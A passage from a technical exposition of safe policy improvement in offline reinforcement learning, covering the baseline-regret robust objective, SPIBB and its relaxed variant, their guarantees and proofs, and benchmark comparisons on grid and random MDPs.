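$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \big( \rho(\pi, \xi) - \rho(\pi_b, \xi) \big) .$$

The amount by which a policy falls short of the baseline in a given model is its baseline regret, so this is the same as minimising the worst-case baseline regret. (Later work on neural networks calls the idea relative pessimism.) The proof of safety takes two lines. If the true model $M^*$ lies in $\Xi$, then

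$$\rho(\pi_S, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*) \;\ge\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \big( \rho(\pi_S, \xi) - \rho(\pi_b, \xi) \big)$$

$$\ge\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \big( \rho(\pi_b, \xi) - \rho(\pi_b, \xi) \big) = 0 .$$

The first line holds because the minimum covers every model in the set, including the true one. The second holds because $\pi_S$ has the best worst-case difference of all policies, and the baseline is one of those policies.

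With the Weissman error function, the true model lies in $\Xi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so this is safe policy improvement with tolerated loss $\zeta = 0$. The argument applies to every policy at once, so an algorithm can choose its policy with the same data it used to build the plausible set, without holding out a test set. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, since an algorithm that always returned the baseline would also satisfy it.

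One of the paper's examples shows how much the shared model matters. The baseline takes a suboptimal action in one state, where the transitions are known exactly, and the optimal action in another, where the outcome could be very good or very bad. The optimal policy differs only in the first state, where it gains 1.

| Policy | Return if the uncertain outcome is good | Return if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
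| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary robust test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the optimal policy, although that policy beats the baseline by 1 in both models. The test would accept the policy only if the gain exceeded 20, and this threshold grows without limit as the uncertain outcome becomes more extreme. The regret objective accepts the optimal policy because the uncertain outcome affects both policies equally and cancels out.

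The cancellation is only partial in the three-action example. The method applies because success and failure can be treated as next states with known rewards of 1 and 0. With 100 visits, the intervals for A and B overlap, and the regret objective keeps the baseline. If the estimates matched the true rates and the counts grew in proportion, the objective would start to move the baseline's probability for A to B at about 2,100 visits. It would keep C's probability at 3% until about 3,300 visits, because C's success rate could still be higher than B's. The ordinary robust test would need about 5,600 visits to accept a policy that always takes B.

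### Why the safest improvement may be random

An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state. Petrik and colleagues show that this is not true of the regret objective. In their example there are two plausible models and two ways to improve on the baseline:

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Guaranteed gain over the baseline |
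|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action beats the baseline in one model and only matches it in the other, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them by coin flip gains 0.5 on average in both models. The ordinary robust test would keep the baseline, because the best worst case and the baseline's best case are both 2.

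The best deterministic policy guarantees a gain of 0, compared with 0.5 for a randomised one, so the loss from allowing only deterministic policies has no bound as a ratio. Randomising hedges between the models. The guarantee covers the average over coin flips, so a single episode can still bring no gain.

### How much return safety can cost

A safe policy may still be far from the best one. Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues limits the distance. Write $\Phi(\pi)$ for the performance loss of a policy, which is the true return of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ minus the true return of $\pi$. If the true model lies in the plausible set, then

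$$\Phi(\pi_S) \le \min\left\{ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \big( \bar e_{\pi^*} + \bar e_{\pi_b} \big),\; \Phi(\pi_b) \right\} ,$$

where $\bar e_\pi$ is the average of the error function over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the true environment. The second term restates safety, since a policy at least as good as the baseline cannot lose more than the baseline does.

The first term follows because the true gain of $\pi_S$ over the baseline is at least its worst-case gain, which is at least the worst-case gain of $\pi^*$. The loss of $\pi_S$ is therefore at most the true gain of $\pi^*$ minus its worst-case gain. By the value-error lemma, this difference is at most the possible error in the return of $\pi^*$ plus the possible error in the return of the baseline.

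Theorem 8 gives the corresponding bound for the policy $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ that is optimal in the estimated model:

$$\Phi(\pi_{\text{sim}}) \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} e(s,a) .$$

This bound depends on the largest error over all state-action pairs, so a single pair without data can make it uninformative. The largest possible $\ell_1$ error is 2, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound becomes $1{,}520\,R_{\max}$, although no two returns can differ by more than $40\,R_{\max}$. Laroche and colleagues report that the maximum error would have been 2 in all of their experiments. Theorem 5 ignores errors at state-action pairs that neither the optimal policy nor the baseline visits. The policy obtained by solving the estimated model is also not guaranteed to be safe, so $\Phi(\pi_b)$ does not bound its loss.

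Petrik and colleagues call the guarantee in Theorem 8 weaker, but its bound isn't always numerically looser. If the error is the same everywhere, the first term of Theorem 5 is twice the bound in Theorem 8, because it counts the error once for each policy. Theorem 5 also doesn't show the advantage of the regret objective over the ordinary robust test, because they prove the same bound for both. The last step of its proof bounds the two policies' errors separately, which loses the cancellation that gave the regret objective its advantage in the ±10 example.

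### Why the exact problem is hard to solve

Finding $\pi_S$ is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst model for one fixed policy. When the objective is a single policy's return, backward induction can find the worst model by choosing the worst transitions at each state. When the objective is the difference between two returns, the worst model must be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. These goals conflict at transitions that both policies use, and the best choice there depends on the rest of the model, so the problem can't be solved one state at a time. A rectangular set therefore doesn't make this problem tractable, as it does the ordinary robust problem.

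The proof translates a standard hard problem in logic into this one. The logic problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a given formula. Petrik and colleagues construct a decision process in which each choice of transitions stands for an assignment, and the difference between the returns reaches −2 only if that assignment satisfies the formula. An efficient way to find the worst model would therefore solve the logic problem efficiently.

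The problem becomes tractable if the transitions for the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model, so subtracting it doesn't affect which policy is best. This reduces the problem to an ordinary robust decision process, which is solvable in polynomial time.

### The approximate algorithm

The practical algorithm in the paper treats this special case as if it always held. It assumes a deterministic baseline and replaces the error function with

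$$\tilde e(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi_b(s), \\ e(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It then solves the robust problem with the smaller plausible set. The resulting policy replaces the baseline's action only if the alternative looks better even in its worst case. In the ±10 example, this finds the optimal policy.

Petrik and colleagues justify the change by arguing that the baseline often collected the data, so the estimates for its own actions should be good. They add that errors in these transitions often affect both policies similarly and mostly cancel. However, if a deterministic baseline collected all the data, it never tried another action in any state, so the algorithm has no evidence for choosing a different one. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as data from another policy or knowledge of how the system works.

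Setting the errors to zero also invalidates the two-line proof, which requires the true model to lie in the plausible set. The smaller set fixes the baseline's transitions at their estimates, and estimates from a finite dataset are almost never exactly right. The paper does not prove a safety theorem for this algorithm.

A weaker guarantee does follow from its value-error lemma. Consider a hybrid model with the estimated transitions for the baseline's actions and the true transitions for all others. Whenever the true model lies in the original plausible set, the hybrid lies in the smaller one, so the new policy does at least as well as the baseline in the hybrid. Moving from the hybrid to the true model changes each policy's return by a limited amount. The new policy $\tilde\pi$ therefore satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

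$$\rho(\tilde\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} (\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2) ,$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the average errors on the baseline's actions along the paths of the new policy and the baseline. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and averages of 0.01, the tolerated loss is $7.6\,R_{\max}$, which is large when returns can span at most $40\,R_{\max}$. The approximation thus gives up the tolerated loss of zero that made the original theorem attractive, and the replacement is only useful if the estimates for the baseline's actions are very accurate.

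### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The paper's appendix describes a simpler method, the reward-adjusted decision process. It keeps the estimated transitions and lowers the reward of each action according to its uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, e(s,a) .$$

The penalty is the most that the transition error at this pair could change the discounted value of what follows. Any policy's return in the adjusted model is therefore a lower bound on its true return, provided that the true model is plausible. Since $e(s,a)$ shrinks with the square root of the count, the penalty has the form

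$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the discount factor, the size of the problem and $\delta$. The algorithm finds the best policy in the adjusted model and accepts it only if its adjusted return is above the baseline's best case.

This only requires solving an ordinary decision process, which is easier than solving a robust one. But the adjusted return is never higher than the robust worst case, and it can be much lower, because the penalty assumes that a wrong transition could always lead to a state with the most extreme possible value, even if no such state is nearby. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relates similar penalties to "soft" robust decision processes, and interprets several other cautious methods as robust problems with particular plausible sets.

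The penalty the theory requires can be far too large to use. Laroche and colleagues calculated a $\kappa$ of about 100 for a grid of 25 states in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. They tried smaller values without the acceptance test and found that 0.003, about 33,000 times smaller, worked well. At 0.004 or more, the policy avoided the goal because the penalties outweighed the reward. At 0.002 or less, it behaved much as if there were no penalty.

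Even at 0.003, where the method's average on this grid was high, some runs with small datasets did very poorly. On randomly generated decision processes the method was often unsafe, and on a simulated helicopter task no value between 0.001 and 0.1 brought its performance near the baseline's. No safety theorem covers a penalty chosen this way, and finding the right value requires trying policies in the real environment or a good simulator.

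### How the methods performed

Petrik and colleagues compared four methods: solving the estimated model, the reward-adjusted method, the ordinary robust test and their approximate regret algorithm. One test problem represented customers using a website as a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows. Columns represent stages of the interaction and determine the reward, while rows represent something like the customer's satisfaction. An action to move between columns fails 90% of the time in one row and 20% or 30% of the time in the others. The baseline was the best policy that ignores the rows.

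Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, where it did much better than the other methods. The policy from the estimated model could be significantly worse than the baseline when data were scarce, and the reward-adjusted method was extremely conservative.

A uniformly random policy collected the data for this experiment, so the baseline's actions had no more records than the others. The algorithm did well even though the assumption that their transitions are known was therefore false, which suggests that errors in the baseline's transitions partly cancelled. But the averages do not show how often a policy fell below the baseline, which is what a safety guarantee limits. Even if all 40 runs had been safe, the true failure rate could still be 7%.

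The second problem was the battery trading task. The physics of charging is well understood, so the only uncertainty is how prices move between 10 levels. Estimating these price movements takes far less data than estimating the transitions of all 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline was the best policy for a simplified version with only 3 price levels. The approximate algorithm had the best results at most dataset sizes, though the averages cover only five runs.

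Prices move the same way whatever the trader does, but the algorithm treats the price movement as known when the trader takes the baseline's action and as uncertain otherwise. It therefore penalizes departures from the baseline even though the data are no less informative about the other actions. The discount factor was 0.9999, which corresponds to a horizon of 10,000 steps. At that horizon, Theorem 5 gives useful information about the loss only if the two average errors add up to less than about 0.0001, so the theorem does little to explain the good results.

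Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their benchmarks for three reasons. First, they consider it very restrictive to assume no error in the baseline's transitions. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action, as it did in all of their experiments, this assumption removes the error everywhere and the algorithm becomes Basic RL. In the three-action example, it would then pick C, as the greedy learner does. Second, they consider the algorithm too slow, except on simple tasks, for the many runs needed to test safety empirically. Third, they argue that it needs a conservative acceptance test to keep a safety guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

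The objection about random baselines is the most serious because it concerns what the method does rather than its speed. Petrik and colleagues assumed a deterministic baseline, but many baselines that produce useful data are random. The complaint about speed is less convincing, since the approximate algorithm solves a robust decision process and Laroche and colleagues included the ordinary robust method in their benchmarks. The published algorithm also has no acceptance test, so a user would have to add one, which would reintroduce the comparison of different models that the regret objective was meant to avoid.

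The ordinary robust method did badly in those benchmarks. On the 25-state grid, the acceptance test made it return the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Without the test, its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. They did worse than Basic RL's policies, both on average and over the worst 1% of runs. Choosing the policy with the best worst case, without comparing it with the baseline, can therefore produce a poor policy.

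The theorems cover only errors in the transitions, because Petrik and colleagues assume the rewards are known. They call the extension to estimated rewards straightforward and omit it. The two-line proof still holds if the plausible set also includes every plausible reward function, as it does in the version that Laroche and colleagues use. But the tractable special case then requires the rewards of the baseline's actions, as well as their transitions, to be known exactly, so the approximate algorithm would ignore errors in both instead of only in the transitions.

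### Smaller plausible sets

Later research has tried to make the plausible set less pessimistic without losing the guarantee. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that a set containing the true model with probability $1-\delta$ gives valid lower bounds for all policies and all value functions at once. A user only needs a valid bound for the policy that the algorithm returns. For the value function $\hat v$ that the algorithm computes for it, the plausible set at each state-action pair only has to satisfy

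$$\min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \hat v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P^*(s'|s,a)\, \hat v(s') .$$

The set can exclude the true probabilities as long as it contains one distribution that gives $\hat v$ an average no higher than they do.

The set and the value function $\hat v$ depend on each other, so the method starts with a guess for $\hat v$ and uses samples from a Bayesian posterior to build the smallest set that is safe for it. It then solves the robust problem, adds the new value function to its list and enlarges the set to be safe for every function on it. It repeats these steps until the set is safe for the value function it produces. The loop might never end, in which case the algorithm can use an ordinary Bayesian set wherever the safety condition still fails.

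Petrik and Russell tested the bounds on a single transition to five possible states, using 200 simulated datasets and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The Hoeffding and ordinary Bayesian sets never failed, so they were more conservative than required. The new method failed 5% of the time, as intended. On the RiverSwim benchmark, it gave much tighter bounds than the ordinary Bayesian sets but never failed in 100 repetitions, so it was still more conservative than necessary.

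Lobo and colleagues go further and build no explicit set. They compute the value of a state as

$$v(s) = \max_a \text{VaR}_\alpha\Big[ \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'|s,a) \big( r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \big) \Big] ,$$

where $\tilde p$ follows the posterior distribution and $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the highest value that the quantity in brackets reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This amounts to using a plausible set whose size, with enough data, doesn't depend on the number of states. The size of ordinary Bayesian sets grows with that number.

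Both methods give a lower bound on the return of one policy, not on the difference between two. They can make the ordinary robust test less strict, but they would not fix it in the ±10 example, because the uncertainty there is real and even a perfectly chosen set would have to include both outcomes. Only comparing the two policies in the same model removes the problem.

Other work changes the shape of the set. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) computes an exact interval for each transition probability, which gives a box-shaped set, and proves that this box is always tighter than the smallest box around the $\ell_1$ set. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses intervals and plans for the worst case within them. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) extends the high-probability guarantee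 to general state spaces, including continuous ones, assuming the set can be chosen large enough to contain the true distribution with the desired confidence.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the independent worst cases of a rectangular set also cause excess caution in high-dimensional problems. In the battery problem, a rectangular set includes models in which prices tend to fall after the trader buys and rise after the trader sells, even though the trader does not affect prices. The regret objective has the same weakness wherever the two policies take different actions, because the set includes models in which the baseline's action has a good outcome and the alternative has a bad one.

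*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem by placing the set around the estimated values of the actions in a state. A box-shaped set treats the errors in these values as unrelated. An ellipsoidal one can capture that two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, so it excludes many combinations of values that a box would allow.

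## Copying the baseline where data are scarce: SPIBB

The regret objective is hard to solve because it compares two policies across every plausible model. Laroche and colleagues replace that comparison with a rule that uses only the counts. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the dataset. It chooses freely among the other actions, treating the estimated model as correct. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sums up the rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it". "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the resampling method that Thomas and colleagues use.

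The starting point is a consequence of Theorem 8 from Petrik and colleagues. Write $V_{\max}$ for the largest absolute value that a return can take. If every state-action pair satisfies

$$N(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2} \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} ,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the best policy in the estimated model falls short of the baseline by at most $\zeta$. A single action that the baseline rarely takes is enough to break this condition. SPIBB allows the condition to fail at any number of pairs, as long as the new policy leaves the baseline's probabilities unchanged there.

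### The rule and the algorithm

The user picks a count threshold $N_\wedge$. All state-action pairs with smaller counts form the bootstrapped set $\mathcal{B}$, and the new policy has to satisfy

$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_b(a|s) \quad \text{for all } (s,a) \in \mathcal{B} .$$

Write $\Pi_b$ for the set of policies that meet this constraint. The baseline itself is one of them. SPIBB returns the policy in $\Pi_b$ with the highest return in the estimated model:

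$$\pi_{\text{SPIBB}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} \rho(\pi, \hat M) .$$

It finds this policy by policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a loop that starts from the baseline. The evaluation step computes $Q(s,a)$, the expected return in $\hat M$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. In each state, the improvement step copies the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped action and assigns the remaining probability to the non-bootstrapped action with the highest $Q$. The loop ends when the policy stops changing.

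This loop converges to the best policy in $\Pi_b$ (Theorem 1 in the paper). It adds negligible computation to ordinary policy iteration, so the method runs about as fast as Basic RL.

In the three-action example, set the threshold at 10. Only C, with three records, is in the bootstrapped set, so it keeps its probability of 0.03. The remaining 0.97 goes to B, whose estimate of 0.59 beats A's 0.50. The true success rate rises from 0.534 to

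$$0.97 \times 0.6 + 0.03 \times 0.4 = 0.594 .$$

The greedy learner fell to 0.4 on the same data, and the regret objective stayed with the baseline.

SPIBB did well here partly because the estimates correctly ranked B above A. With 60 tries of A and 37 of B, A looks better in about 17% of datasets. SPIBB would then give A the 0.97 probability and succeed at a rate of 0.497, which is 0.037 below the baseline. A threshold of 10 therefore allows some mistakes but prevents the worst one in this example, which would lower the success rate by 0.134.

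The constraint also rules out some safe changes. Even if C had failed in all nine tries, it would keep its probability of 0.03. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that SPIBB doesn't find the best policy among all those that lose at most $\zeta$ in every plausible model. It searches a smaller set for which a guarantee is easy to prove.

### What Theorem 2 guarantees

The main result is Theorem 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the SPIBB policy satisfies $\rho(\pi_{\text{SPIBB}}, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta$, where

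$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi_{\text{SPIBB}}, \hat M) - \rho(\pi_b, \hat M)\big] , \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} .$$

The square root is the error function from the opening section, evaluated at a count of $N_\wedge$. It bounds the error at every pair the algorithm is allowed to change. Theorem 8 used the largest error over all pairs instead, whereas here the user sets the bound by choosing the threshold. Raising $N_\wedge$ fourfold halves this part of $\zeta$, but puts more pairs in the bootstrapped set and leaves less room to improve on the baseline.

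The factor $4V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ converts a one-step error into a difference between two returns. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it equals $80\,V_{\max}$. In general $V_{\max}$ can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor can grow with the square of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. But in a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, $V_{\max}$ is 1 whatever the discount factor. Laroche and colleagues therefore describe their bound as linear in the horizon for a fixed $V_{\max}$, and contrast it with importance sampling, where the data requirement can grow exponentially.

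The expression in square brackets is the estimated gain, the amount by which the new policy beats the baseline in the estimated model. It can't be negative, because the baseline belongs to $\Pi_b$ and SPIBB picks the best policy in that set. In the three-action example it is 0.057, close to the true gain of 0.060. A larger estimated gain reduces $\zeta$, and if the gain exceeds the error term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a strict improvement. The guarantee is valid even though the same data are used to choose the policy and estimate its gain, because the error bound holds for all the candidate policies at once, as with the regret objective.

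Nobody knows the estimated gain before running the algorithm. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, set it to zero to work out in advance which threshold guarantees a chosen $\zeta$:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2} \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} .$$

This is four times the count that Theorem 8 requires, but it applies only to the pairs where the policy changes. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) also states the guarantee without the estimated gain. In practice, researchers tune $N_\wedge$, and at the values they use, the error term is far larger than any possible loss.

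### How the proof deals with rarely visited states

SPIBB controls what the new policy does in a poorly recorded state, but not how often it visits that state. Suppose the dataset contains action $a$ in state $s$ 12 times, and $a$ always leads to state $x$. In $x$ the baseline chooses among four actions with equal probability, and each appears three times in the dataset. With a threshold of 10, the new policy must copy the baseline in $x$, but it may take $a$ every time it is in $s$. If the baseline seldom took $a$, the new policy may visit $x$ far more often than the baseline did. Its predicted return then depends on estimates for four actions with three records each, and the error function at a count of 3 is too large for the value-error lemma to give a useful bound.

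The proof, in the paper's appendix, avoids this problem by treating $a$ and everything that follows in $x$ as a single step. The 12 records of $a$ in $s$ are also 12 samples of a longer sequence, in which the agent takes $a$, arrives in $x$, follows the baseline there, and moves to the next state. The new policy copies the baseline in $x$, so it produces the same sequence after $a$. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on the 12 samples of the whole sequence, and the counts of 3 within it no longer matter.

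Laroche and colleagues build such a sequence, called an option, for every well-recorded action in every state. The option starts with that action. In each state it then reaches, it takes each bootstrapped action with the baseline's probability. With the remaining probability it stops, and the policy chooses the next well-recorded action. Because options can last for different lengths of time, choosing among them is a semi-Markov decision process. Every policy in $\Pi_b$ corresponds to a policy that chooses among these options, and vice versa. The new process doesn't have the constraint, so ordinary policy iteration converges.

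Since every option starts at a pair with at least $N_\wedge$ records, one number bounds the errors in all of them:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} .$$

The rest follows the value-error lemma. An option can last many steps, so the reward it collects can be as large as $V_{\max}$, and an error of $\epsilon$ in that reward costs up to $\epsilon V_{\max}$. An error of $\epsilon$ in where the option ends costs up to $\epsilon V_{\max}$ as well. Adding the two and summing over the horizon gives, for any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi_b$,

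$$|\rho(\pi, M^*) - \rho(\pi, \hat M)| \le \frac{2\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} .$$

The true return of the SPIBB policy is therefore at least its estimated return minus this amount, and the baseline's true return is at most its estimated return plus this amount. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives Theorem 2.

Laroche and colleagues suspect that the bound on a single policy's error could be half as large, but they have not proved it. Halving the bound would cut the required threshold by a factor of four, back to the count in Theorem 8.

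A rigorous version would have to settle two more details. First, the inequality behind $\epsilon$ applies to the average over complete recorded sequences, but the estimated model assembles each sequence from its parts. In the example, the model averages the outcomes of each action in $x$ separately and weights them by the baseline's known probabilities of 1/4. The two averages are close when the counts match those probabilities, but if one of the four actions were missing from the 12 records, the model would have no estimate for an action the new policy takes a quarter of the time. Second, the inequality applies to options chosen before anyone looks at the data, but here the options depend on the bootstrapped set, which depends on the data.

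### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and its bound depends on the number of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that existing guarantees of this type largely concern such tabular problems, where the algorithm stores a separate entry for each state.

SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities to copy them. Laroche and colleagues consider it more natural to assume that these are known than to assume that the baseline's performance is, since the aim is to improve an existing policy. The probabilities are known for a policy trained in a simulator or a dialogue system designed by hand by experts, but not for a doctor's past decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) study the case where the baseline has to be estimated.

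The baseline must also have collected the data. As a footnote to the proof explains, the recorded sequences are samples of the options only if the policy that generated them took the bootstrapped actions with the baseline's probabilities. If another policy had favoured one of the four actions in $x$, the 12 sequences would reflect behaviour that the new policy does not reproduce.

Finally, the errors in transitions and rewards must both stay within their bounds at every well-recorded pair. The theorem allows this to fail with probability $\delta$, under the usual assumption that the records are independent samples from an environment that doesn't change.

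### The relaxed variant

An action that failed in all nine of its tries keeps its probability under SPIBB, which seems wasteful. Laroche and colleagues therefore also test a relaxed variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it:

$$\pi(a|s) \le \pi_b(a|s) \quad \text{for all } (s,a) \in \mathcal{B} .$$

Its improvement step sorts the actions of a state by estimated value and works down the list. Each bootstrapped action it meets gets its baseline probability. The first well-recorded action gets everything that is left, and all actions further down get zero. The paper illustrates the difference with one state and four actions:

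| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Count reaches threshold | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither version raises the probability of action 4, whose high estimate may be due to luck. Only the relaxed version drops action 1. If every action in a state is uncertain, the two versions behave identically, because one action's probability can fall only if another's rises.

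In the three-action example, C's estimate of 0.67 is the highest, so the relaxed variant keeps C's probability at 0.03 and returns the same policy as SPIBB. In most datasets, though, C succeeds at most once in three tries. The relaxed variant then usually drops C and always takes B, which raises the success rate from 0.594 to 0.6.

The relaxed variant still converges, but it loses the safety guarantee. It drops actions based on estimates that may come from two or three records. The proof also fails because the new policy no longer follows the baseline in states with few records, so the recorded sequences are no longer samples of its behaviour.

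The loss can be large even when the baseline rarely takes the action. Consider a machine that earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. When it is broken, the baseline attempts a repair on 10% of steps and otherwise waits. Each attempt carries a small penalty and succeeds half the time, and a repaired machine never breaks again. Suppose the dataset contains three repair attempts and 27 steps of waiting. With probability 1/8 all three attempts failed, and in the estimated model repair then only lowers the return. The relaxed variant stops attempting repairs, so its return from the broken state is 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the baseline's return from that state is about 9.7, ignoring the repair penalties. SPIBB would have kept attempting repairs on 10% of steps and matched the baseline's return.

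Despite such cases, the relaxed variant was safer than SPIBB in most of the experiments. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the data: a reasonable baseline tends to take good actions often and bad ones rarely, so the actions with few records are usually the ones worth dropping. The advantage disappeared when a uniformly random policy collected the data.

### Results on a small grid

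The first benchmark is the 5 × 5 grid on which the robust and reward-adjusted methods performed poorly. A player starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The player chooses one of four directions, then moves that way with probability 0.75, the opposite way with probability 0.05 and to each side with probability 0.10. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6.

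Laroche and colleagues did 100,000 runs for each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. In each run they generated a new dataset, computed a policy with every method and evaluated each policy in the true environment. They report the mean over all runs and the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the mean over the worst 1% of runs, here 1,000. This is a far more demanding test of safety than the averages over 40 runs or fewer that Petrik and colleagues reported.

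| Method | Mean performance | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | Above the baseline, but far from optimal | Very poor, sometimes even with large datasets |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Cautious with little data, slightly better than Basic RL with more | Nearly safe |
| Robust method, without its acceptance test | Worse than Basic RL | Too low to appear on the paper's graph |
| Reward-adjusted method, penalty 0.003 | Among the two best | Catastrophic runs with small datasets |
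| SPIBB | Close behind the two best | Slightly below the relaxed variant |
| Relaxed variant | Among the two best | Above the baseline throughout |

Basic RL's failures are striking because the problem has only 100 state-action pairs. The baseline visits some of these pairs so rarely that even a large dataset may contain them only once or twice. Suppose the goal is to the north and the dataset records "south" only once in some state, in one of the 5% of cases where that action moves the player north. In the estimated model, "south" then always moves the player north, so it looks better than "north", which works only 75% of the time. The learned policy therefore chooses "south", which usually moves the player away from the goal.

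Basic RL's mean performance also did not rise steadily with the amount of data. A likely explanation is that the implementation gave untried actions the worst possible value, so the learner avoided them. With more data, some of these actions appear once in the dataset, which makes them more dangerous because the learner treats that single record as reliable.

For their comparison with high-confidence policy improvement, Laroche and colleagues used the t-test version of that method because they found the exact bound too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. They tried ten values for the failure probability and kept $\delta = 0.9$ as the best compromise. At that setting the test can accept a bad policy in up to 90% of datasets, so its guarantee does not explain the method's nearly safe results.

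SPIBB wasn't safe with a low threshold and datasets of 10 trajectories, where its worst 1% of runs fell slightly below the baseline. At a threshold of 20, both versions were safe and still came close to the best policy on large datasets. Higher thresholds made them steadily more conservative.

### Random environments and baselines of different quality

A single grid could happen to suit one method, so the second benchmark generates a new environment for every run. Each has 50 states and four actions, and each action leads to one of four possible next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the state hardest to reach from the start. The datasets contain 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

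The benchmark also varies the quality of the baseline. A parameter $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.9 sets the baseline's performance between that of a uniformly random policy and that of the optimal one:

$$\rho(\pi_b, M^*) = \eta\, \rho(\pi^*, M^*) + (1-\eta)\, \rho(\pi_{\text{unif}}, M^*) .$$

Laroche and colleagues rescale the results so that 0 means the baseline's performance and 1 means the optimal policy's.

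With a poor baseline ($\eta = 0.1$), SPIBB was too cautious. Almost any sensible change improves such a policy, and Basic RL and the reward-adjusted method had the best results on average and over the worst runs. Both versions of SPIBB did worse on small datasets, where they had to copy a nearly random policy in most states, but they caught up as the data grew.

The results reverse when the baseline is good ($\eta = 0.9$), because most changes to it now reduce performance. The relaxed variant had the best mean, followed by the reward-adjusted method and SPIBB, with Basic RL not far behind. Laroche and colleagues judge that only the two SPIBB versions were safe over the worst 1% of runs, a difference mostly not visible in the means.

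They add that a rescaled score of −0.5 would still be good with this baseline, which is so close to optimal that the score corresponds to a fall from $\eta = 0.9$ to $\eta = 0.85$. They also say that Theorem 2 predicts a loss of this kind, since it guarantees safety only up to $\zeta$. That is true only in a weak sense, because any loss would be consistent with the theorem at the threshold of 10 used here, so the evidence for safety in these tests comes from the 100,000 runs.

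Across all baselines and dataset sizes, the relaxed variant with a threshold of 10 performed at least as well as the baseline over its worst 1% of runs. The reward-adjusted method fell below the baseline in a large share of cases, mainly with good baselines or small datasets. At $\eta = 0.9$, the relaxed variant was slightly unsafe when the threshold was too low. Raising the threshold made it safe, and it still improved somewhat on the baseline.

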